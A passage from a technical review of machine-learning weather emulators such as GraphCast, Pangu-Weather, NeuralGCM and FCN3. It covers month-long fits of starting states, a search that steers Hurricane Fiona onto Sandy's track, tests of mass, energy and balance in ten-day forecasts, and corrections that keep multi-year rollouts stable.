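In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeated the exercise for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these dates, they used higher numerical precision and fitted 32 days of weather. Those forecasts kept useful skill, by meteorologists' usual standard, for 27.5 days, about twice the usual estimate of the limit of predictability. The adjustments to the starting state were about as large as its typical uncertainty. Averaged over the year, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5.

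None of these is an ordinary forecast, because the method needs the weather of the coming weeks to find the starting state. The result shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting state. That would be hard to achieve if its large-scale dynamics were badly wrong. But the search may instead have adjusted roughly 11 million numbers until the errors in the starting state cancelled the errors in the network.

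Vonich and Hakim consider a version of this objection, that they have produced adversarial examples, the small tailored changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. They reply that such attacks increase a network's error whereas their search reduces it, that ten times as many adjustments gave almost no further gain, and that the changes form large, physically sensible patterns. The first reply is weak because an attacker who wants a particular wrong label also minimises an error, measured against that label. The third is better. Vonich and Hakim also repeated twelve cases with MERRA-2, a NASA reconstruction of past weather on which GraphCast had not trained, and the gains were as large or slightly larger.

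Over the 732 cases, the adjusted states cut Pangu-Weather's error by 21% at day 4, when its gain was greatest, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gap is technical, because Pangu-Weather takes one state as input instead of two, has no input for vertical motion, and runs on a finer grid. But the heatwave was evidently a favourable case for the transfer, and much of each adjustment was specific to GraphCast.

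In November 2026 Vonich and Hakim, in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this directly. They kept the starting state from ERA5 and instead made a small correction to 64 of GraphCast's weight matrices for each forecast. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state. When they adjusted both at once, they could shift the correction almost entirely to one or the other and still get a similar improvement. A better fit to the weather is therefore not enough to determine whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

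In the next experiment, the search changed the starting state only when doing so also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Otherwise, it changed GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two emulators' gains shrank from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts, with both corrections, improved about as much as before. Some of that narrowing was built in, because Pangu-Weather was used both to select the changes and to measure their success. The two emulators may also share errors, because both were trained on ERA5. Still, the result suggests that much of the earlier correction compensated for GraphCast's own errors, and that a smaller part improved the estimate of the atmosphere.

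The month-long forecasts are relevant to a second dispute, over whether tiny errors in small, fast motions limit forecasts to two weeks. Vonich and Hakim think their results suggest that such errors affect the large scales only weakly. But the 1° version of GraphCast has too coarse a grid to represent those motions, so it cannot show their effect.

### Turning Fiona into Sandy

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used the same search to look for a small change to the atmosphere of 22 September 2022 that would have sent Hurricane Fiona along Hurricane Sandy's path. Fiona moved north over the Atlantic and came ashore in Nova Scotia, whereas Sandy, in 2012, turned west and struck the East Coast of the United States. The search used NeuralGCM on its coarsest grid, 2.8°, and minimised the sum of three terms: the gap between the 48-hour forecast and a very deep low near Sandy's landfall,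 the size of the change to the starting state, and the size of the jump in the first hour, with the last term included to discourage noise.

After 1,000 adjustments, Fiona turned sharply west and deepened to 919 hPa. In the unaltered forecast it had reached 976 hPa near Nova Scotia, and Sandy's lowest pressure was 940 hPa. The change worked mainly by weakening a trough in the jet stream and moving it slightly west, so that it merged with the hurricane. Applying only the part of the change outside the hurricane still deepened the storm to 954 hPa, while changing only the hurricane left its path much as before. Four other Atlantic hurricanes gave similar results, with pressures of 922–936 hPa. The finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose neural networks were trained separately, put the altered Fiona within one coarse grid cell of the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa.

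Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts from random changes of the same average size, and none produced a comparable storm. In the altered forecast, the trough was −22 °C at 500 hPa as the storm began to deepen rapidly. The lowest temperature that weather balloons had recorded at Wallops Island, Virginia, for that date and hour was −21 °C. The event therefore looks physically possible but rare, though the method doesn't estimate its probability. The storm's intensity also depends on the penalty they chose. A penalty five times as large gave 940 hPa, and no penalty gave 896 hPa.

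According to Hakim and Agrawal, Tim Whittaker and Alejandro Di Luca had earlier used this kind of search on the 2021 heatwave and produced a forecast 3.7 K hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary forecasts. The Fiona result is limited evidence about learned dynamics because NeuralGCM's solver, not its neural network, computes how the trough and the hurricane move and merge. The model also cannot resolve a hurricane's core. Its forecast of Fiona from the unaltered starting state had a central pressure of 976–990 hPa, compared with 930–935 hPa in the real storm. Hakim and Agrawal want to see the altered starting states run in a high-resolution physics-based model, and to repeat the search with other differentiable models.

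## Mass, energy and force balance in ten-day forecasts

Planted disturbances and gradients show how an emulator reacts to a change. A simpler test is to check the output of an ordinary forecast for physical consistency. Over ten days, the mass of dry air should stay constant, winds outside the tropics should be close to geostrophic balance with the height field, and air should rise where the winds below it converge. Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF ran checks of this kind on Pangu-Weather in 2023, and much of the later work builds on his measures or responds to his results.

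### Too smooth and too balanced

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, first examined the energy spectrum, which splits the wind field into waves and gives the energy at each wavelength. A wave's wavenumber is the number of such waves that fit around the globe. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy from wavenumbers 60–80 upwards, which are waves shorter than 500–700 km, or roughly 20 times the model's grid spacing. Most of the loss occurred in the first day of the forecast. Forecasts from the version of the IFS that produced ERA5 had almost the same spectrum as ERA5.

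Averaging over possible outcomes explains only part of the loss of small-scale energy. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which shows how much detail a forecast should lose to uncertainty. After 12–24 hours the ensemble mean had lost almost none of its small-scale energy, while Pangu-Weather had lost much of its own. By day 5 the ensemble mean had also smoothed the larger weather systems, but Pangu-Weather had not. Pangu-Weather is therefore not simply forecasting the conditional mean. The difference at day 5 probably comes from its training. Huawei trained each of its networks on a single step of at most 24 hours, so they did not learn to smooth for uncertainty five days ahead.

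Bonavita also examined the ageostrophic wind, the part of the wind left after subtracting the geostrophic wind. This part is small, but outside the tropics it accounts for most of the rising motion that makes cloud and rain, because the geostrophic wind hardly converges or spreads out. Both parts were too weak in Pangu-Weather's forecasts, and the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind started below ERA5's and fell further with lead time. The ratio of divergence (the rate at which air spreads out) to vorticity (its rate of spin) fell in the same way, while in the IFS it stayed close to ERA5's.

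Pangu-Weather does not forecast vertical motion, but the conservation of mass determines it from the horizontal winds:

ω(p) = ω(pₛ) − ∫ ∇·u dp

Here ω is the vertical velocity in pressure units, pₛ is the surface pressure, ∇·u is the divergence, and the integral runs from the surface up to level p. Over the oceans, vertical motion at 500 hPa was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the IFS version used to produce ERA5 and about half as strong as in the operational IFS, which has a finer grid.

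Taken literally, the falling ratio means that the winds fit the height field more closely, because the ageostrophic share is smaller. Bonavita instead reads it as a sign that wind and height become increasingly inconsistent. The forecasts lose departures from balance, which is a real physical fault because those departures drive the weather. Smoothing should produce this fault, since broad balanced waves survive averaging, while fronts and narrow bands of ascent, whose positions are uncertain, mostly cancel.

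He also argues that smoothness explains some of Pangu-Weather's accuracy. Between days 3 and 10, Pangu-Weather had slightly lower errors than the IFS and clearly higher errors than the ensemble mean, which is smooth because it averages many forecasts. His evidence about balance is limited, since he studied one emulator and averaged the wind profiles over three days in September 2023. The published version, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), added GraphCast and FourCastNet.

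### Nine measures over a year of forecasts

*PhysMetrics.Weather*, by Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, covers much more data. For each day of 2020, they took one ten-day forecast from each of five models in the public archive WeatherBench 2: HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and FuXi, another emulator trained on ERA5. They used ERA5 as the reference, then repeated the work with ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of current conditions.

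Three of the measures are budgets. The mass of dry air is

M_d = ⟨pₛ/g − W⟩

where W is the water vapour in the column above each square metre and ⟨ ⟩ sums over the area of the globe. Surface pressure divided by gravity gives the mass of all the air in the column. Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to M_d over the forecast and divide its slope by the starting mass, which gives a drift in percent per day. It should be zero.

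The mass of water is M_w = ⟨W⟩. Evaporation and rain change it, so they subtract the trend in ERA5 over the same days. They treat total energy in the same way:

E = (1/g) ⟨∫ (c_p T + Φₛ + L_v q + ½(u² + v²)) dp⟩

The first term combines the heat in the air and the potential energy of the column above the ground, Φₛ is the geopotential of the ground, L_v q is the heat stored in water vapour, and the last term is kinetic energy.

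The spectral ratio R(k) is the forecast's kinetic energy at wavenumber k divided by ERA5's, using winds at 500 hPa. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which R(k) falls below one half for five wavenumbers in a row. Two further measures summarise the error in the size and shape of the whole kinetic energy spectrum.

The balance measures compare departures from balance. Kasteleyn and colleagues take the root-mean-square difference between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind, excluding latitudes within 10° of the equator, and subtract the same quantity for ERA5. A positive result means more imbalance than in ERA5, and a negative one means less. For hydrostatic balance they do the same with the mismatch between the thickness of the 850–500 hPa layer and its temperature:

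ε = |(Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R T̄ᵥ ln(850/500)|

T̄ᵥ is the layer's mean temperature, corrected for moisture. The ninth measure compares the distribution of lapse rates, the rates at which temperature falls with height.

| Measure | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air, % per day | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | no data |
| Water, % per day | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | no data |
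| Energy, % per day | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 | no data |
| Effective resolution at 12 hours, km | 112 | 269 | 320 | 315 | 334 |
| Effective resolution at day 10, km | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance at day 10, m/s | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 | +28.8 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance at day 10, m²/s² | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |

The budget rows give the average drift over ten days. The archive has no humidity for FuXi, so its budgets are missing.

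### Lost air and extra water

GraphCast loses 0.0031% of its dry air per day, or about 0.03% in ten days. The average pressure at the Earth's surface is about 985 hPa, so the ten-day loss is 0.3 hPa, or about 1.6 trillion tonnes of air. This is too small to notice on a weather map, where pressure varies by tens of hectopascals, but it is ten times the drift in HRES. At the same rate, the loss would exceed 10 hPa in a year.

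The total water in GraphCast's atmosphere rises by about 1.8% relative to ERA5 over ten days. The atmosphere holds roughly 25 mm of water, so the surplus is a little under 0.5 mm averaged over the globe, compared with nearly 30 mm of rain in the same period. If all the surplus comes from an imbalance between evaporation and rain, that imbalance is less than 2%. Pangu-Weather dries by 2.7%. HRES, the physics-based model, dries by 1%, so it is a somewhat better reference here than the emulators.

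Total energy drifts less in GraphCast than in HRES. Converted to a flux, HRES loses about 3 watts per square metre, Pangu-Weather about 5 and GraphCast about 0.7. GraphCast's loss is small because two errors partly cancel. Its extra water vapour stores heat equivalent to a gain of about 1.3 watts per square metre, so the other forms of energy must have lost about 2.

These numbers depend on a conversion. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast sea-level pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used a standard temperature profile to convert it to surface pressure. They tested the conversion on HRES, for which they had the true surface pressure. After 12 hours, the converted values gave a false drift of +0.0144% per day, compared with +0.0004% from the true values, because the conversion adds a daily cycle. GraphCast's drift of +0.0091% at 12 hours is therefore probably an artefact. By day 10, both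 methods gave the same drift for HRES, so GraphCast's ten-day loss looks real.

NeuralGCM's near-perfect conservation of dry air is much weaker evidence than it seems. The archive has neither surface pressure nor sea-level pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's. The dry mass they computed is therefore ERA5's total mass minus NeuralGCM's water, and it would have stayed nearly constant even if NeuralGCM had gained or lost dry air. They acknowledge that the measurement no longer describes a closed system, but argue from a separate test on HRES that the long-term trends are still reliable. That test cannot show this, because HRES conserves mass anyway, and a model that lost air would also pass if ERA5's pressure replaced its own. The result for water is more informative, since the humidity comes from NeuralGCM and ERA5's pressure only determines where each column ends.

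Because ERA5's own budgets do not close, a model with perfect budgets could still show a drift against ERA5. When Kasteleyn and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the operational analysis as the reference, Pangu-Weather's water drift at 12 hours rose from +0.06% to +0.21% per day, while GraphCast's ten-day drift stayed at +0.18%. The 12-hour figures are therefore not very informative. The ten-day figures depend little on which of the two references is used, though both references come from the IFS.

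### How much detail survives

The effective resolution of GraphCast is 320 km after 12 hours, 870 km after five days and 1,127 km after ten, on a grid with 28 km spacing. By day 10 it has therefore lost more than half of the energy in waves 1,000 km long, the size of an ordinary storm system. Pangu-Weather's effective resolution levels off near 500 km, probably because its 24-hour network needs only ten steps and Huawei did not train it on long rollouts. By day 10, FuXi has lost half the energy in waves of 3,000 km and gained some at the finest scales. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that the gain is noise from the grid.

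HRES stays at 112 km, the lowest value the measure can give on this grid. NeuralGCM stays at 315 km, the lowest value possible on its coarser 0.7° grid, so it keeps at least half of ERA5's energy at every scale the measure covers.

Effective resolution depends on the choice of one half as the threshold. GraphCast's at day 10 is 702 km with a threshold of 30% and 2,107 km with 70%. At 90%, NeuralGCM has an effective resolution of 2,502 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,668 km. Kasteleyn and colleagues reject 90% as too sensitive to small deviations, which is reasonable. They also reject it because it ranks NeuralGCM below Pangu-Weather despite NeuralGCM's known ability to represent fine detail, which is circular. Even at one half, their appendix gives 1,251 km for GraphCast, while the main table gives 1,127 km. The growth with lead time appears at every threshold, so it is safer to rely on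 that than on any single figure.

HRES has more small-scale energy than ERA5, and the spectral measures also count this difference as error. An emulator trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's smoothness. When the reference is the operational analysis, which has a finer grid than ERA5, HRES's spectral error at day 10 falls from 0.67 to 0.15 and GraphCast's rises from 2.37 to 2.97.

Pangu-Weather's forecast accuracy was only weakly related to its physical consistency. Kasteleyn and colleagues correlated its daily forecast errors with its scores on eight of the measures and found that the shared variance never exceeded 21% and was usually under 5%. They compared different days for a single emulator, so the result does not show whether more accurate emulators are less consistent than others.

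### Wind, height and temperature

In Kasteleyn and colleagues' table, the excess geostrophic imbalance at day 10 is 2.08 m/s for GraphCast and 1.76 m/s for Pangu-Weather, at least ten times the 0.17 m/s for HRES. They write that all three models follow the reference for geostrophic balance, but the table does not support this for the two emulators. The mistake probably comes from the scale of the chart, which has to fit FuXi's 28.8 m/s.

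After 12 hours, GraphCast's winds are 0.25 m/s closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5's, but by day 5 they are more than 0.40 m/s further from it. Pangu-Weather's are 0.95 m/s further from balance than ERA5's after only 12 hours. This seems to contradict Bonavita, who found that Pangu-Weather's winds were too close to geostrophic. Differences in method could explain the discrepancy. Bonavita compared average wind speeds poleward of 20°, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues squared the departures from balance, which gives more weight to the largest, and included latitudes down to 10°.

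Those low latitudes make the measure very sensitive to noise. The geostrophic wind is calculated from the height difference between neighbouring grid points, divided by the Coriolis parameter. At 45°, an error of 1 m between points 56 km apart creates a false wind of 1.7 m/s. At 10°, where the Coriolis parameter is a quarter as large, the same error creates 7 m/s. An emulator could therefore weaken real ageostrophic winds by smoothing the weather, yet still create false ones by adding roughness of a metre or less to its height field. Recomputing both measures over the same latitudes would show whether this happens.

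Hydrostatic imbalance, by contrast, is lower in every model than in ERA5. ERA5's imbalance comes mainly from interpolating between levels and from assimilation, with little from real departures from hydrostatic balance, so a lower value does not imply better physics. The hydrostatic formula uses a layer's mean temperature, which must be estimated from a few levels, and the estimate is worst where temperature changes abruptly with height. Smoother forecasts have fewer abrupt changes, so the formula fits them better. GraphCast's imbalance falls further below ERA5's as its forecast gets blurrier, from 4 m²/s² below at 12 hours to 19.5 m²/s² below at day 10. The day-10 difference is small, equivalent to 0.13 K in the layer's temperature or 2 m in its thickness.

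Lapse rates differ only slightly between models. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM appear to beat HRES on them, but only because ERA5 is the reference. HRES does better than both when the operational analysis is the reference instead.

Kochkov and colleagues compared the vertical profiles of geostrophic and ageostrophic wind in their own model, NeuralGCM, and in GraphCast and HRES with those in ERA5. GraphCast's error grew with lead time. NeuralGCM's profiles were closer to ERA5's and stopped deteriorating after the first few days, and HRES's were slightly closer than NeuralGCM's. NeuralGCM's good balance is due more to its solver than to its neural network.

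### Comparing like with like

The ageostrophic wind and the divergence are concentrated at small scales, so any smooth field has less of both, even if its wind and height are consistent with each other. It is therefore unclear whether a blurry forecast should have to match ERA5 in full detail.

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, tested this on GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a small emulator with a 1.5° grid. They computed the same two ratios as Bonavita for 48 forecasts from 2020. GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than full ERA5 at most levels, and ArchesWeather was much closer, with ratios about 0.1 lower. Most of the difference disappeared when they reduced ERA5's energy at each wavenumber to match the emulator's.

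This answers part of Bonavita's critique well. The emulators had learned wind and height fields that fit each other about as well as ERA5's do when the emulators and ERA5 are equally blurred. But Beylich and colleagues examined a single step of 6 or 24 hours, when the blurring is mild. Bonavita's ratios kept falling over five days, and the imbalances in *PhysMetrics.Weather* kept growing over ten. The same comparison at day 10 would show how much of the late difference is blur, but the forecasts would still be blurred. A forecast with the right balance for a 1,000 km resolution still lacks the vertical motion that produces heavy rain.

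The ageostrophic share of the wind can also stay realistic while the wind weakens. *Run it Back* (2026) tested two generative models that reconstruct the days leading up to a known final state instead of forecasting the days ahead. For the 500 hPa wind between 30° and 60° latitude, the ageostrophic share in one model, Rewind-AR, stayed within 0.017 of ERA5's. Far from the known state, however, its winds were 1.1–1.8 m/s too slow, and its height gradients had weakened by nearly the same amount. In the other model, cBottle-video, the wind weakened more than the height gradients did and the ageostrophic share was 0.06–0.09 too high, so generative sampling does not by itself guarantee balance.

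### A regional emulator in a windstorm

The main fault of global emulators is that their forecasts are too smooth. Bris, a regional emulator from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, has a further fault. Its grid spacing is 2.5 km over and around Scandinavia and about 31 km elsewhere. Its developers trained it on 43 years of ERA5 and then on only 3.3 years of high-resolution analyses.

Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, tested Bris on Poly, the storm that struck the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. They compared Bris with MEPS, a physics-based model on the same 2.5 km grid whose analyses served as training data for Bris. By ordinary measures Bris did well. Six hours ahead, it placed the storm's centre about 17 km from the analysed position, against 14 km for MEPS, and its wind-speed errors were lower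 than those of MEPS. But it underestimated the strongest surface winds, with a peak of 23.5 m/s against 26.4 m/s in the analysis.

Geostrophic balance does not hold inside a storm, so Pasquini and colleagues kept only the points where it should. They used the Rossby number, which compares the acceleration of air along its path with the Coriolis effect:

Ro = |(v·∇)v| / (f|v|)

Where Ro was below 0.1, Bris's ageostrophic winds at 500 hPa were consistently stronger than those in MEPS and the analysis. Bris's winds also grew with lead time, while those in MEPS stayed steady. The cause was fine-grained noise in the height field. On a grid this fine, a height error of 10 cm between points 5 km apart creates a false wind of about 1.7 m/s. Most of the excess disappeared after Pasquini and colleagues averaged each point with its neighbours in a 13 × 13 square, about 32 km wide. That width is close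 to the resolution of the ERA5 data used for most of Bris's training.

The test of mass conservation gave a similar result. Where air spreads out horizontally, the vertical motion has to change with height to compensate, so maps of the spreading and of this vertical change should show opposite patterns. They did in MEPS and the analysis. In Bris, the patterns were roughly opposite in the broad band of rising air around the storm, but at smaller scales the relation broke down into noise.

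Near the centre of a storm the centrifugal force also matters, and the balance becomes

u²/r + fu = ∂Φ/∂r

where u is the wind around the centre and r is the distance from it. Here Bris was closer to balance than the physics-based model. Its departures mostly stayed within 5 m/s, while those in MEPS and the analysis reached up to three times that. Pasquini and colleagues had fitted a smooth function to the height field before taking the gradient, which removed the noise. What remained was the familiar smoothness, with a weaker storm and too little of the real imbalance that comes from the storm's movement and convection. They conclude that Bris reproduces the balanced part of the flow much better than the departures from it, so its output is unsuitable for studying how a storm develops.

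These results come from one storm and one version of Bris. The cause of the noise is also unclear. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the short high-resolution training or the stretched grid may be responsible, since they know of no global emulator with comparable noise. FuXi's large imbalance at day 10 may be a counterexample.

### Accuracy against detail at the forecast centres

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues show the benefits of smoothness more clearly, because they compare emulators that differ in their training. They examined 122 ten-day forecasts per model from 2024. At day 10, every emulator had too little energy in 250 hPa winds at wavelengths shorter than about 2,000 km.

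The emulator from the China Meteorological Administration had the lowest temperature errors after day 7. It was also the smoothest, with too little energy even at wavelengths of 8,000 km. Its developers had fine-tuned it on errors out to day 10, and its forecasts resemble the mean of an ensemble. The German weather service trained its emulator on single three-hour steps and on a 13 km grid. That emulator kept the most energy over a broad range of scales, but its errors grew faster than the others'.

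Some physics-based models are also unrealistic. The Brazilian centre's model damps waves over a wide range of scales, which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute to excessive numerical dissipation.

Some emulators also forecast negative rainfall. An unconstrained network can do this because its output can be any number. Where the true amount is zero, a forecast of −0.1 mm has the same squared error as one of +0.1 mm. Developers can prevent negative forecasts by passing the output through a function that turns negative values into zero, as ECMWF does in AIFS ENS. Applying the function only after training would raise the total forecast rainfall, because it would remove the negative values without reducing the positive ones.

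### Repairs and their cost in accuracy

Closing the global budgets does not appear to reduce accuracy. A typical fixer computes the global total after each step, compares it with the budgeted total, and multiplies a field by one factor to remove the difference. Correcting GraphCast's loss of dry air would take a factor of about 1.000008 every six hours. In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) designed schemes for dry air, water and energy that work with any architecture, and tested them on FuXi. Rainfall forecasts improved most, with skill rising 5–7% on SEEPS, a score that measures rain forecasts relative to the local climate. They attribute this gain to the water budget, which reduces the emulator's tendency to forecast too much drizzle.

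As expected, the schemes did not improve the energy spectrum, because multiplying by a global factor changes the total without moving energy between scales. They also cannot detect local errors. An emulator that destroyed water over the Amazon and created the same amount over the Pacific would satisfy the global budget. Conservation imposed by a developer is also not evidence that the network learned it.

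Hydrostatic balance is a local constraint that applies to every column of air. In principle, the thickness formula makes it easy to impose. Given the temperatures and one height, a program can calculate the remaining heights, so the network need not forecast them separately. In *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance to Improve Global ML Weather Prediction*, Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025) built an emulator that approximately preserves the balance. They knew of no earlier pure emulator that enforced a local constraint from the momentum equations. Several measures of performance improved, mainly from days 7–10 onwards. Emulators satisfy the balance closely at each step, so the late gain is consistent with small inconsistencies building up over a rollout.

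Restoring small-scale energy is harder, because squared error rewards its removal. One way is to change the training objective. For a forecast with amplitude σ and correlation ρ, the squared error 1 − 2ρσ + σ² also equals

(1 − σ)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first part penalises the wrong amplitude and the second penalises the wrong position. The second part shrinks as σ does, so a network can lower its error by weakening its storms. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* proposes replacing the σ in the second part, separately at each scale, with the larger of σ² (the forecast's energy) and 1 (the truth's energy). With ρ = 0.5, halving the amplitude from σ = 1 then raises the error from 1.0 to 1.25, whereas the original formula lowers it to 0.75.

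Kochkov and colleagues trained the deterministic NeuralGCM with a squared error that excluded small waves at longer lead times, so that the loss did not penalize the model for misplacing unpredictable details. They also added one term to match the spectrum to ERA5's and another to discourage systematic bias. The resulting spectra stayed roughly constant through the forecast, but the forecasts were still blurrier than those of HRES. A later probabilistic version of Bris has a spectral term in its objective and better fine-scale structure, but Pasquini and colleagues did not test its balances.

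A solver provides most of these properties directly, but NeuralGCM, which includes one, takes about six times as much computing to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. The other kind of hybrid, a complete physics-based model that forecasters nudge towards an emulator's large-scale flow, avoids this extra computing because both parts already exist. Three centres contributed such hybrids to the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues. These hybrids follow the emulator at wavelengths longer than 2,000–2,500 km and leave shorter wavelengths to the solver.

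At day 10 the hybrids had nearly the same spectra as their physics-based parent models, with much more energy at small scales than the emulators that guided them. Their temperature errors at 500 hPa were 0.1–0.2 K larger than the emulators', and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attributed this to the restored small-scale variability. The hybrids still had too little energy near the cut-off wavelength, because the solver was following a large-scale flow from the emulator that had already lost some.

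## Whether temperature, pressure and wind stay coupled over weeks and years

Deterministic emulators stay close to hydrostatic balance for the first ten days, but developers train them on rollouts of a few days, which gives little guidance about later behaviour. An emulator that has learned how temperature, height and wind constrain one another should keep them consistent after hundreds of steps. Correcting one of the three should also move the other two towards the right values. Two teams tested these predictions in 2026.

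### How long rollouts fail

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) ran eight emulators for two simulated years each, or 2,920 six-hour steps. It checked for values that grow without bound ("blow-up"), loss of the seasonal cycle, and more small-scale energy than ERA5 has. The original FourCastNet blew up after about ten days, and GraphCast after 315 to 453 days, depending on the variable. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it lost its seasonal cycle of surface temperature after about four months, probably because it receives no date as input. Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM (an emulator built for climate-length runs) stayed finite and mostly kept their seasons.

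AIFS is the clearest example of variables losing their coupling. Its 500 hPa height blew up near the poles after 21 days, while its 500 hPa temperature and sea-level pressure did not blow up in two years. In the real atmosphere, the height of a pressure surface cannot blow up while the pressure and temperature of the air below it stay normal.

### Imbalance before failure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, asked whether such a mismatch appears early enough to warn of a failure. They ran 20 forecasts with FourCastNet 3 (FCN3), a probabilistic emulator with a 0.25° grid, using five random seeds for each of four start dates in 2021. All 20 blew up, 18 of them within a year.

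Kasteleyn and colleagues had measured the mismatch between a layer's thickness and its temperature between 850 and 500 hPa. Wang and colleagues computed much the same mismatch for all 12 layers between FCN3's pressure levels and called its root-mean-square over the whole grid D. In ERA5, D lies between 83 and 145 m²/s². They set an alarm threshold of 157 m²/s², equivalent to about 16 m of height.

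In every run, D crossed this threshold 58 to 293 days before the failure, with a median of 66 days. At the crossing the forecasts still looked normal, and the median error in global surface temperature was 0.06 K. The imbalance had built up in the tropical stratosphere between 50 and 100 hPa, well above the layer that earlier tests had checked. The typical mismatch there was equivalent to 3.9 K, or about 79 m of thickness, compared with 1.6 K in ERA5. Twenty days after the crossing, the air at 100 hPa was 2.7 K too cold, and after about a month the global surface temperature was wrong by more than 10 K.

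The median makes the warning look clearer than it was. In ten of the 20 runs, D crossed the threshold and then fell back below it for a time, and the 293-day lead is measured from one of these temporary crossings. D also does not detect failures that keep the variables consistent, which other emulators had.

### Correcting the state at each step

A warning doesn't show that imbalance contributes to the failure. To test that, Wang and colleagues built HADRIAN, a program that sits between one FCN3 forecast step and the next and needs no training. It computes D for each new state and passes the state on untouched until D first exceeds the threshold. From then on it corrects every state, in this order:

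1. If the average westerly wind at 50 hPa near the equator has reached 80 m/s for two days, HADRIAN reduces it. Each step removes a tenth of the excess over the normal range for the date. In ERA5 from 2000 to 2015 this wind never exceeded 17.4 m/s.
2. If the average 2-metre temperature along a circle of latitude, taken separately over land and sea, lies more than 4.5 standard deviations from its normal value, HADRIAN removes half the excess, up to 1 K.
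3. HADRIAN keeps the forecast temperature and humidity, calculates the thickness they imply for each layer between 300 and 50 hPa, and stacks the layers on top of the forecast 300 hPa height. It then moves the forecast heights a tenth of the way towards the result, by at most 2.5 m per step.

In its last stage, HADRIAN normally targets ERA5's average mismatch for that place and month, because a target of zero would push even a balanced column away from its proper height.

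All 20 runs then lasted the full two years, as did 20 more from 2023, all of which had failed without the correction. Five corrected runs from 2017 continued for 50 years without blowing up, but there were no uncorrected runs to compare them with. The corrected two-year runs kept 93–97% of ERA5's variance in passing storms, so the correction did not stabilize them by damping the weather.

With only the height adjustment removed, all 20 runs failed, at nearly the same time as with no correction. With only the wind limit removed, the 12 runs that developed the runaway jet failed and the other eight survived. Removing only the surface limit did not affect survival. Imbalance is therefore part of the cause of the failures, at least in FCN3, but the height adjustment alone prevented only nine of the 20.

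When FCN3 receives corrected states, its next forecasts return to ERA5's range of balance and exceed the threshold on at most 6.8% of steps. The network keeps a balanced state nearly balanced but doesn't reliably bring an unbalanced one back. A hydrostatic solver cannot have this fault because it computes the heights from the temperatures at every step. FCN3 has instead learned to imitate balanced maps closely, which works as long as its inputs resemble them.

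The corrected runs also lose realism because they describe a fixed climate. The normal ranges come from 2000–2015, and FCN3 receives no sea temperatures. Corrected runs started in 2017 stay colder than ERA5 for 2023–2025.

### Five other emulators

Wang and colleagues then ran five more emulators from 15 November 2021, each with and without an adapted HADRIAN. D crossed the threshold in all five, and the paper reports an improvement in four.

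| Emulator | Day of crossing | Uncorrected | With adapted HADRIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 41 | Arctic warms strongly; temperature extremes implausible from day 414 | Extremes plausible for two years; global mean too cold |
| GenCast | 52 | Fails in the tenth month | Follows the seasons for about 20 months, then cools sharply |
| Aurora | 351 | Stable, with a cold bias | Smaller cold bias in the second year |
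| AIFS | 37 | Extremes implausible from day 38; Antarctic warms late in the run | Extremes plausible until day 446; Arctic too cold at the end |
| FuXi | 26 | 1.0 K too cold after a year | 12.9 K too cold after a year |

This evidence is much weaker than the FCN3 result because each emulator has only one pair of runs, and four of the five adaptations include limits made for that model, such as climatological bounds on GenCast's stratospheric wind, temperature and moisture. With the height adjustment alone, the GenCast run ended on day 157, well before the uncorrected run did. In Aurora, a limit on polar stratospheric humidity restored the balance without any height adjustment. FuXi also lost geostrophic balance and drifted in surface temperature and mass, so repairing one relation was not enough to fix it.

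### Stability through smoothing

SFNO and Aurora run stably for two years without correction, but they lose fine detail. Both lose energy in temperature and wind towards small scales, and at the finest scales their 850 hPa wind has less than half the energy of ERA5's. In the northern hemisphere, SFNO keeps 80% and Aurora 69% of ERA5's storm variance, against 93% for the corrected FCN3 runs of 2021. Part of this gap comes from training, since SFNO and Aurora are deterministic and FCN3 is not.

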